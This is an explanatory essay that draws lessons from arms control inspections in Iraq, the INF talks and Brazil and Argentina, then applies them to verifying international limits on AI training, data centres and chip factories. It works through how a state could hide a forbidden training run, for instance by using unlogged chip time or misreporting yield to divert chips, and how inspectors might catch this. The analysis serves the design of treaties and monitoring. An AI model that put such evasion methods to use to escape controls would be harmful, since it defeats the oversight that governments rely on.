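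Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq's Special Security Organization was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate one activity without learning about the other. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to security sites of this kind or to Saddam's palaces. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

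In the early 1930s the British navy opposed inspections because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers worried that if France found out about the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspections.

During the first INF talks, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides reached agreement after the United States limited its demand for access to missile factories to one plant, at Votkinsk.

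The evidence that leaders worried about exposure is good, especially because much of it comes from private discussions. It is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman claim that without this worry, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. But Iraq lied about Al Hakam to protect a weapons factory, and Coe and Vaynman accept the Iraq Survey Group's finding that Saddam planned to resume his programmes once sanctions ended.

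Another reply, from Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, is that governments have to want an agreement before the details of inspection can matter. They may also negotiate to gain an advantage over a rival, one of three purposes that Maurer distinguishes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it through a treaty, which is cheaper than an arms race. That works only if both states agree about who would win the race.

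The INF case also suggests that the danger of admitting inspectors depends partly on who is judging it. Soviet missile factories held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but the leaders who took over in 1985 decided that the military's objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting Soviet power. In her latest book, Vaynman argues that domestic changes such as new leadership can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). If so, a state that refuses inspectors may later admit them even if the technology stays the same.

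Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that tells the other side only whether the monitored state is complying. Both sides would have to trust that third party, so the misuse of UNSCOM did harm beyond Iraq.

### What happens after detection

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an essay called "After Detection—What?" The debate at the time was mostly about how to detect violations of arms control agreements. Iklé argued that what a violator gains or loses depends on how other governments respond.

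Iklé set out four kinds of consequence for violating an agreement in a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further (Iklé, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, 1960).

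A response that only restores the situation before the agreement may deter very little cheating. If the injured country builds the weapons it had agreed not to build, the violator loses the benefits of the agreement but keeps its head start. The violator can still gain from cheating unless it valued the agreement very highly or the response goes further.

Detection is a weak deterrent without an agreed response, because the violator can hope that little will happen. Governments first have to decide whether the evidence is good enough, then which penalty to impose and who should bear its cost. Meanwhile, the violator can offer talks or trade deals to whichever government is least eager to act.

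The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research group, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants the arms control process to continue. Governments do sometimes act quickly. In 1992 the Security Council took no more than a day to condemn Iraq's refusal to destroy its machines for making missiles. But the Council was united then, and Iraq had just lost a war.

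Agreeing on a response in advance solves some of these problems. Under the 2015 Iran deal, a single participant could start a process to restore UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. European governments used this power in 2025, but Iran then cancelled its new agreement on inspections, so the penalty for obstructing inspectors helped to reduce their access further.

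The size of the penalty also matters. Mathews's proposal relied on a single penalty, overthrowing the violator's government. That might deter a secret nuclear programme, but few governments would start a war over a missile that flew 33 kilometres too far. A state could exploit this by committing violations too small to trigger the penalty. Smaller penalties for smaller violations would be more believable, provided that the violator still lost more than it gained.

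Leaving the response open doesn't guarantee restraint either, since a government tired of waiting may act alone. Israel did so in June 2025, long before the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

### States that may not want weapons

The IAEA's inspections have lasted for decades in Japan, Brazil and Argentina. These may not count as successes for monitoring, because the three governments may not want nuclear weapons, and inspections would then have had nothing to prevent. Coe and Vaynman leave states that would not arm anyway out of their model, since such states need no agreement to stop them. The model may therefore exclude some of the longest-running inspections.

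The objection is harder to apply to Brazil and Argentina than to Japan. They were rivals, and both had developed uranium enrichment in secret under military rule. In 1991 they created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. However, civilian governments had taken over in the 1980s, and their presidents had begun visiting each other's nuclear sites before the agency existed. The two governments therefore wanted to cooperate before the inspections began, and this probably helped to bring the inspections about.

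Selection effects can also make monitoring look worse than it is. The Security Council imposed its most intrusive inspections on Iraq because Iraq was especially hard to trust. A simple comparison with Japan might therefore suggest that heavy monitoring makes states cheat.

Iraq after 1998 is a useful case because its monitoring changed while its leaders stayed the same. Iraq went back to banned missile work but did not resume making chemical weapons. Monitoring had probably been restraining the missile work, while sanctions or fear of later discovery were enough to restrain chemical production. But this is only one country, and its permitted missile industry made the banned missile work unusually easy to resume.

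Researchers can also compare sites within one state, which holds the leadership constant. While inspectors lived near Yongbyon, North Korea left its sealed fuel rods alone but pursued uranium enrichment elsewhere. Iraq similarly avoided using machines that were on camera. Both cases are fairly good evidence that monitoring changes where states cheat, but weaker evidence that it makes them cheat less overall.

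The best evidence about a state that has never been caught cheating would come from its government's private records. Minutes might show that leaders considered a bomb and rejected it because inspectors would notice, or that they never seriously considered one. The Iraqi recordings show how much such material can reveal, but they became available only because the regime fell. Another test could come if a new leader of a monitored state wanted a bomb. Researchers could then see whether he gave up the idea, cheated in secret or expelled the inspectors first.

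Monitoring may have been useful to both Brazil and Argentina even if it never deterred either of them. Each had a reason to keep a weapons option open in case the other was doing so. Regular inspections gave each government evidence about its neighbour that it could not get from a promise.

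## Monitoring how AI data centres are used

Brazil and Argentina send inspectors into each other's nuclear plants. If the United States and China wanted similar evidence about each other's AI programmes, they would need to know where the AI chips are and what they are computing. To locate the chips, inspectors could start with the methods UNSCOM used in Iraq. Finding out what they are computing is much harder, because a data centre training a forbidden model can look almost the same as one answering questions from the public.

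### Finding and counting the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so their output is easier to track. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a forbidden training run may not need one conspicuous building.

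In the simplest method, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could begin this almost immediately, according to the March 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI employed both Scher and Thiergart and wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

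Other MIRI researchers have turned the idea into treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The proposed treaty would give governments 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any registered chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

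Undeclared chips are harder to find in smaller groups. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Enforcing a limit of 16 H100s would therefore depend heavily on sales records, police work and informants.

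Investigations can be slow. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American agents and Singapore police carried out on-site checks, but the case was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

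No international body can demand a register, either. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible counterparts for AI, and rates hardware inventories low on feasibility for this reason. It rates a shared database of public information much higher, since researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Such a database could help inspectors spot a site missing from a register, but it could not show that the register was complete.

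Several servers could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from at most about 300 kilometres away. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place, and MIRI doesn't think current chips are secure enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it.

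### Why the chips' work is harder to check

The owner of an AI data centre can switch 10,000 chips from inference to training in seconds by loading different software. Inspectors would not detect the switch by counting the chips, because the count changes only if someone moves them.

As with Al Hakam's fermenters, evidence of permitted use, however much there is, cannot prove that the chips never ran a forbidden job. The best evidence would be the software, the training data and the model itself, but these are what a company or an army most wants to keep secret.

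### How long a forbidden run takes

AI researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report runs above 10^26 operations. Suppose a treaty banned runs of that size, and a data centre had 100,000 chips that each did 4×10^14 useful operations a second:

100,000 × 4×10^14 = 4×10^19 operations a second

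10^26 ÷ (4×10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the owner secretly used only a tenth of the chips, the run would take about 290 days.

Inspectors who visited monthly could miss the entire 29-day run. Weekly visits, if each were certain to detect a run in progress, would leave governments at least 22 days to respond. In 1992, Iraq resisted demands over its missile-making machines for longer than that.

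A visit every three months would leave about 200 days before the 290-day run finished. But an owner with ten sites of 10,000 chips each might be able to link them and finish in about a month. Governments therefore have to base the inspection interval on how many chips can work together rather than how many are in one building.

A lower limit leaves much less time. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. At the same speed per chip, the times are:

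| Chips used | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take two years instead of five to perform 10^24 operations, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic. On either assumption, no schedule of visits could give warning of a run of that size at a large data centre. Inspectors would have to be there all the time, or the equipment would have to prevent such a run.

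Detecting a training run after it finishes may be too late, because the trained model is a file that its owner can copy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a regime that detects a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors can remove a centrifuge, but they would struggle to show that no copy of a model remained.

### Gates, power meters and network cables

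Inspectors could watch the gates of a data centre, as they did at Votkinsk, and check every server that came in or went out, which would help to keep the chip count accurate. But these checks could miss a trained model, which can be sent out over a cable or carried out on a drive. A model made up of a trillion numbers, at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Power meters and heat sensors can show whether chips are running and roughly how hard. Different kinds of work also produce different patterns of power use, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to identify training from these readings if a government was trying to disguise it. It would be easier if the owner briefly showed inspectors its code, so that they could learn what the owner's ordinary work looked like.

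The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing equipment. These could report measurements remotely, but they couldn't show what calculation a chip was performing.

Network traffic is probably more useful. When thousands of chips train a model together, each calculates changes to the model's internal numbers, and the chips repeatedly combine their results. This moves far more data between chips than answering questions in text does. Inspectors could therefore have the owner divide the data centre into groups of chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

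Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips. They think owners could isolate such groups with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. At the speed used above, one isolated group would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations, but about seven and a half months to reach 10^24. The method therefore suits a high limit better than a low one. It would also work less well if developers learned to train large models with much less communication between chips.

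### Accounting for chip time

Inspectors could ask the owner to log every job its chips do. The owner would then have to show that any unexplained chip time was too little for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting", and it works much like the plutonium accounts at Rokkasho.

If inspectors can confirm what 100,000 chips were doing for 95 per cent of the time, the other 5 per cent is equivalent to 5,000 chips working continuously. Those chips would need about 580 days to complete a 10^26 run but only six days for a 10^24 run. As at Rokkasho, a small unverified percentage of a very large total can be enough for a violation.

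The log may be false, so inspectors would re-run a random sample of jobs and compare the results, which they can do if someone has kept the code and data. Inspectors of fermenters and reactors can't repeat last month's batch to find out what the owner really made.

The sample can be small. If each log entry covers 1,000 hours of work by one chip, or one hour by 1,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations fills about 69,000 entries. Inspectors who re-ran one entry in 10,000 would have a 99.9 per cent chance of picking at least one from the forbidden run. A run of 10^24 operations fills only about 690 entries, so they would have to re-run about one in 300 for a 90 per cent chance.

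These figures assume that the log covers every chip and that a re-run always exposes a false entry. An owner could hide work by recording busy chips as idle, but a power meter might show that they were running. The methods are therefore more convincing together.

Tests of these methods have been small so far. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines re-running with network monitoring on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods against a government-funded team of attackers. Both firms have an interest in promoting such tools, so it is reassuring that the attackers control Lucid's test plan and publish the results, including the failures. Neither project shows that the methods would work across 100,000 chips.

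### A data centre that both sides trust

Checking a job by re-running it requires the owner's code and data, which the owner won't want to send to a rival government. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), a report published by an Oxford University group, proposes doing the checks in a neutral data centre that both governments build, inspect and guard.

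While a job runs, equipment at the owner's site computes a short string, called a cryptographic commitment, from the job's code and data. The inspecting government receives the string but can't work out the data from it. Later, the owner sends the data in encrypted form to the neutral data centre, where a program checks that the data match the string and whether the job broke the rules, and releases only the result.

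The commitment works like a seal on a container of plutonium. Inspectors can detect if the owner later substitutes innocent data, but the commitment doesn't prevent cheating. It also can't show that the owner committed to every job, so inspectors would still have to check the hardware and its connections.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses "confidential computing", a feature of some leading chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UN board warns that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount. The other uses new equipment in the data centre's network, but its cost, difficulty and timetable are still uncertain. Harack and colleagues also list a plan for a neutral data centre secure enough for this work among the research still to be done.

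### New hardware on or beside the chip

Future AI chips could report what they were computing or block forbidden work. Harack and colleagues are doubtful about adding such features. AI chips are so complex that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it, so China would have trouble confirming that an American chip had no hidden functions, and vice versa. Even with an acceptable design, the new chips would take years to make up much of the world's supply.

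Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about putting a secure processor beside each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

This disagreement is partly about labels. Harack and colleagues count any verification equipment that isn't on the AI chip itself as "off-chip", and they think some off-chip equipment could be ready in several months. A separate processor might fall into that category. But experts also disagree about whether hardware-based checks between states are feasible. Those consulted by the UN board gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

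### Where the three main proposals differ

| | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Survey of methods | Assessment of which agreements states could verify | Draft treaty |
| Main check on use | Chip-time accounts, re-running, limits on network links | Commitments checked in a neutral data centre | Continuous monitoring on site, by any suitable method |
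| Feasible today | Physical inspections; most other methods need years of research | Nothing adequate for rules on data-centre computing | Monitoring by inspectors with physical access |
| Feasible later | Secure add-on processors, in under two years | Rules on data-centre computing, within five years of serious effort | Secure monitoring features in chips, in two to five years |

Article VII of the draft treaty would require governments to accept continuous monitoring of chip use at every declared site, including inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running of declared work. A technical body would choose the methods and could limit the chips' speed or connections to make training easier to rule out. If the body still couldn't tell whether a site was complying, the site would have to switch off its AI chips.

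That last rule partly explains why Scher and colleagues think their agreement could start with today's technology. Inspectors don't need a reliable test for every use of a chip if they can order chips switched off when their use is in doubt. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that governments can often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more physical access.

Harack and colleagues set a harder test. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, that a treaty may have to cover this work, and that verification must not expose the secrets. They also assume that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Their answer of "no" for today and "yes" after five years of effort is therefore compatible with MIRI's view that inspections could begin now, provided that governments accept much more exposure of their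 secrets.

The three proposals are not independent, because Aaron Scher helped to write all of them. He, Harack and Trager also took part in the UN board's expert discussion. Their agreement that governments could eventually verify rules for data centres is informed opinion, and it would carry more weight if a large test supported it.

### Capability without a large training run

An owner who obeys a training limit can still end up with a much more capable AI system, partly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a level of ability that takes the 100,000 chips 29 days to reach now could take them about ten days next year and about three days the year after.

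Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven. A threshold that seemed cautious when governments signed the treaty could soon be too high, even if everyone complied. The IAEA has less of this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall by two thirds every year.

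An owner can also improve an existing model with comparatively little extra training. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers had published many of them, and no government could recall the copies. The draft treaty would therefore set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of these models.

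The owner may not need more training. Reasoning models do better on some problems when they use more computing on each answer, and that computing counts as inference. Models can also use inference to help with AI research, by writing code or proposing experiments. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up dangerous research much in this way. By July 2026 leading figures in the industry were asking for ways to control the pace of automated AI development, so that judgement may be out of date.

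MIRI proposes restricting research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. This would cover research that data-centre inspectors can't see, but governments would have to monitor researchers as well as data centres.

Inspectors could also monitor inference, but they would have to know about every running copy of a model and find out what people were using it for. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping powerful models in a few highly secure data centres and monitoring those closely, but this can't work for a model that anyone can download. Inspectors might also have to process records of private conversations, which would make monitoring inference much more intrusive than checking for training.

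### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Yongbyon's reactor took about two months to restart after the freeze ended, and Iran would have had to reinstall its stored centrifuges before using them. But the owner of a data centre that is already running can begin a training run almost at once, so inspectors can't count on seeing preparations, although the run itself still takes time to complete.

Chips, like Iran's cylinders of uranium, are also easier to move than a reactor or an enrichment plant. A thousand missing chips would be easy to hide in a warehouse. To use them, the owner would need power, cooling and network links, which make a large secret data centre easier to find than the chips alone.

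Inspectors who arrive after a computation has finished will find no residue like the anthrax spores at Al Hakam or the uranium particles at an enrichment plant. The owner may keep logs, electricity bills and the finished model, but can delete or alter the digital records. Equipment therefore has to record evidence while the chips are working. If monitoring started in 2028, inspectors might never find out what a data centre had trained in 2027.

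Data centres also hold more unrelated secrets than most nuclear sites. The same chips may serve a company's customers, its research staff and an intelligence agency. Under Article VII, military sites could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks, somewhat like the "managed access" that made chemical inspections acceptable. Scher and colleagues admit that other governments might think such exceptions unfair, and a government could use them to hide a violation.

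In some respects, AI is easier to monitor. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. Inspectors can repeat a calculation, which they cannot do with a chemical reaction, and cryptography may let them verify secret information without seeing it. The nuclear experience is therefore a good guide to using inventories, seals and cameras, but a poor guide to judging what the chips are doing.

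### AI computing and the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe rate high-performance computers as low in distinguishability and high in integration. Those ratings would put AI computing in their "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but can't accept them.

Daley, a Canadian computing professor, thinks AI data centres fall between missile silos and biotechnology. A large data centre is visible from outside because it is an industrial site that uses a lot of power. But inspectors who checked how it was used might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites supported the armed forces.

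Distinguishability is therefore high for the existence of a large data centre but low for how its owner uses it. Integration is already high and likely to rise as more businesses and government agencies use AI. A limit on the number of chips would be much easier to verify than a limit on training, though it would also restrict harmless uses.

Re-running and restricted network links could make forbidden training easier to recognise, and a neutral data centre could reduce what inspectors learn. If these measures worked, an agreement on large commercial data centres might leave the dead zone. This is much less likely for data centres that armed forces share with civilian users.

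Daley warns that improvements could also make agreement harder, because AI tools that can detect hidden training in a power record may also reveal military secrets. The inspected government would then release less data, leaving the other side less certain and more inclined to ask for greater access. He proposes that governments test in advance what each method reveals besides compliance, and that the inspected side be able to check what inspectors collected and kept.

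Even with better instruments, governments also have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about risk. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Daley suggests a more modest bargain for AI, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let the other side monitor them, with no limit on their size. Each would get early warning of the other's progress. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would still have little reason to accept, because it would value secrecy more than the warning.

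### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

None of the main public commitments made by December 2026 lets one government check how another uses its data centres. The closest is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July. In it, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter doesn't oblige the companies to let rivals or foreign inspectors use these tools.

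In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements were nearly identical, except that the US version used "super intelligence" where the Chinese version used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

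Later that month President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It covers "internal and external" review of AI technology, according to *白宫与美AI巨头签协议 涉及内外部审查* (王 and 胡, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency. External reviewers might eventually provide useful evidence about American companies, but the accord is between those companies and their own government.

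US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue with China would also cover good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, and the two governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Even a working channel would depend on each side choosing to report its own incidents.

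On 16 November the United States unilaterally restricted China's remote use of American chips. The Korea Times reports that overseas data centres serving companies from countries including China and Russia must now identify their end users. American senators are also considering proposals to track chips. These measures could produce some of the records that a treaty would need, but China has not agreed to them and has good reason to see them as an attempt to hold it back.

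A few days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. At the summit, Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

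Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese, American and British researchers published on 24 November, examines how the two countries might verify AI commitments and where the limits lie. Before the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, an international group of scientists also spent two decades developing and testing ideas that became part of its verification system. Daley doubts there will be that much time for AI.

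## Monitoring chip factories

Inspectors at a data centre can check only the chips they know about. In Iran, the IAEA lost count of the centrifuges once it could no longer visit the workshops that made them. To avoid the same problem with AI chips, inspectors would have to start counting them at the factory.

### From design to delivery

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and sends the design to a manufacturer, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers using lithography machines. These machines draw patterns with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each wafer holds dozens of copies of the processor, called dies, and staff test them before cutting the wafer up.

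Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. A packaging plant then mounts the die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS. Conventional packaging can't make the connections dense enough for modern AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Finally, another company puts the finished chips into servers and ships them to a data centre.

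| Stage | Main companies | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, for the vast majority of AI chips | Designs approved for production |
| Lithography | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of EUV machines | Machines sold, moved and installed |
| Processor wafers | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of advanced production | Wafers in and out, working and failed dies |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Stacks sold to each packaging plant |
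| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Dies and memory in, chips out |
| Delivery | Many server makers and buyers | Chip identifiers at each handover |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production. Packaging is becoming less concentrated, though, so inspectors would have more plants to watch. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (April 2026) reported that orders TSMC couldn't handle were going to SPIL, Amkor and Intel.

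AI's share of demand also varies widely between stages. The four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers, according to the research institute Epoch AI. A CoWoS packaging line is therefore used almost entirely for AI, while an advanced processor factory mostly serves other customers.

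### What Article VI would require

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers chip production. Under it, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared data centre, and would watch for supply chains outside the system.

The treaty's technical body would coordinate monitoring of all factories that make AI chips or might be able to. These include factories that make processor wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and those that do testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors would record production, sales, transfers and installation. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex. A factory that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring is possible.

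The technical body would track every transfer of finished chips, normally approving those between members and refusing those to countries outside the treaty. The rules for manufacturing equipment would be stricter. Even a sale between members would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want to stop a country from joining, building up a chip industry and then leaving. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing new ones for much longer.

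The Council could also cap annual production to prevent stockpiling. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. If chips last five years, replacing them would take about four million new ones a year, and a cap near that level would keep the total roughly steady. Computing power could still grow if the new chips were faster, so the cap would have to limit total performance as well as the number of chips.

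If an owner closed a factory or converted it to other work, monitoring would end once the technical body was satisfied with the process. This seems too lenient, because a former AI chip factory might keep its clean rooms and much of its equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors enter a converted plant for ten years.

Much of the monitoring would take place in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan is not a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips. This precedent is useful, but their treaty also relies on the United States and China each verifying compliance for itself. Taiwan would probably find Chinese inspectors in its most valuable factories much harder to accept than IAEA inspectors at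 its nuclear sites.

### A month's production balance

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 chips, and 70 per cent of the chips work:

10,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 420,000 chips a month

This would be a very large producer. According to Epoch AI, the four biggest chip designers together used only about three times as many wafers in 2025.

Engineers call the share of working chips the yield. If the true yield is 72 per cent and the owner reports 70, he can hide this many chips a month:

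10,000 × 60 × 0.02 = 12,000

After a year he would have 144,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 20 days at the speed assumed earlier for the data centre. Smuggling cases are often much smaller. In December 2025, American authorities shut down a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. At the 2025 price of an H100, that is roughly 5,000 chips.

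If instead the recorded yield is 72 per cent and the true yield is 70, inspectors will look for 12,000 chips a month that never existed. As with Iraq's missing weapons, they might take a mistake in the books for evidence of cheating.

The calculation resembles the plutonium accounts at Rokkasho, except that inspectors can count chips one by one, whereas they have to measure plutonium in solution. Their main problem with chips is verifying the owner's claims about which ones work.

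Inspectors could start by counting the scrapped chips. The 10,000 wafers have room for 600,000 chips, so a factory reporting a 70 per cent yield should have 180,000 failed chips to show. If the owner had reported 12,000 working chips as failed and removed them, the scrap would be 12,000 chips short. If he had left them in the scrap to collect later, one in 15 of the "failed" chips would work, and inspectors who retested 34 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. An honest factory may also throw away a few good chips by mistake, so finding one would justify more tests but wouldn't prove cheating.

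The number of wafers matters even more than the yield. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This would expose a large false declaration but might miss a smaller one. If a factory could process 12,000 wafers a month and declared 10,000, it could use the spare capacity to make 84,000 undeclared chips a month.

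Estimates from outside the factory aren't precise enough either. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute estimates wafer numbers from TSMC's revenue. For TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, the institute's 2025 estimates were 4 to 13 per cent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. Even a 4 per cent error at the example factory would be 16,800 chips a month. Inspectors would therefore have to count the wafers themselves.

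### Later counts that narrow the gap

During wafer testing, manufacturers commonly burn a permanent identifier into each die. The identifier typically records the die's batch, wafer and position on the wafer. Cankaya thinks TSMC almost certainly keeps a record of these identifiers. An inspector can read one through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip. If an inspector found a chip in a working server that the factory had listed as scrap, the inspector would know the yield records were wrong.

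Inspectors can use memory sales records as a check that the processor factory doesn't control. If each chip needs six stacks of HBM, 12,000 hidden chips a month would need 72,000 stacks. The owner would have to get them from one of the three memory companies, and inspectors could compare that company's sales records with the factory's declared output.

The packaging plant also has a yield, because a failed attempt can ruin both the die and the attached memory. If 420,000 dies go into packaging, an error of one percentage point in the estimated yield makes the estimate of finished chips 4,200 too high or too low. Inspectors could reduce the error by counting the failed packages as well.

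They also have to allow for timing. Epoch AI estimates that about ten weeks pass between the completion of a processor wafer and the sale of the finished chip. At any moment, the example factory would have almost a million dies somewhere between those two points. Comparing March's wafers with March's deliveries would mix up different batches, so the balance has to include stocks:

chips delivered = opening stock + working dies made − packaging losses − closing stock

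Some chips stay in stock for much longer. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, and probably planned to sell them to Chinese customers once the United States approved the exports.

After chips leave the factory, inspectors could follow them through a chain of custody, a written record of who is responsible for each chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes checking the record with random audits and holding the last recorded owner responsible if a chip goes missing. This would give sellers a reason to check their customers. The rule is weaker against shell companies like those used by the smugglers caught in December 2025, because the last recorded owner may no longer exist.

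### Keep the factory running or close some lines?

Applying the questions that inspectors faced in Iraq to processor factories fairly clearly favours letting them operate under monitoring. These factories have no record of prohibited work, since making AI chips is legal. They also make chips for phones, cars and medical devices, so closing them would do enormous civilian damage. Inspectors can tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large HBM capacity and its circuits for matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in AI.

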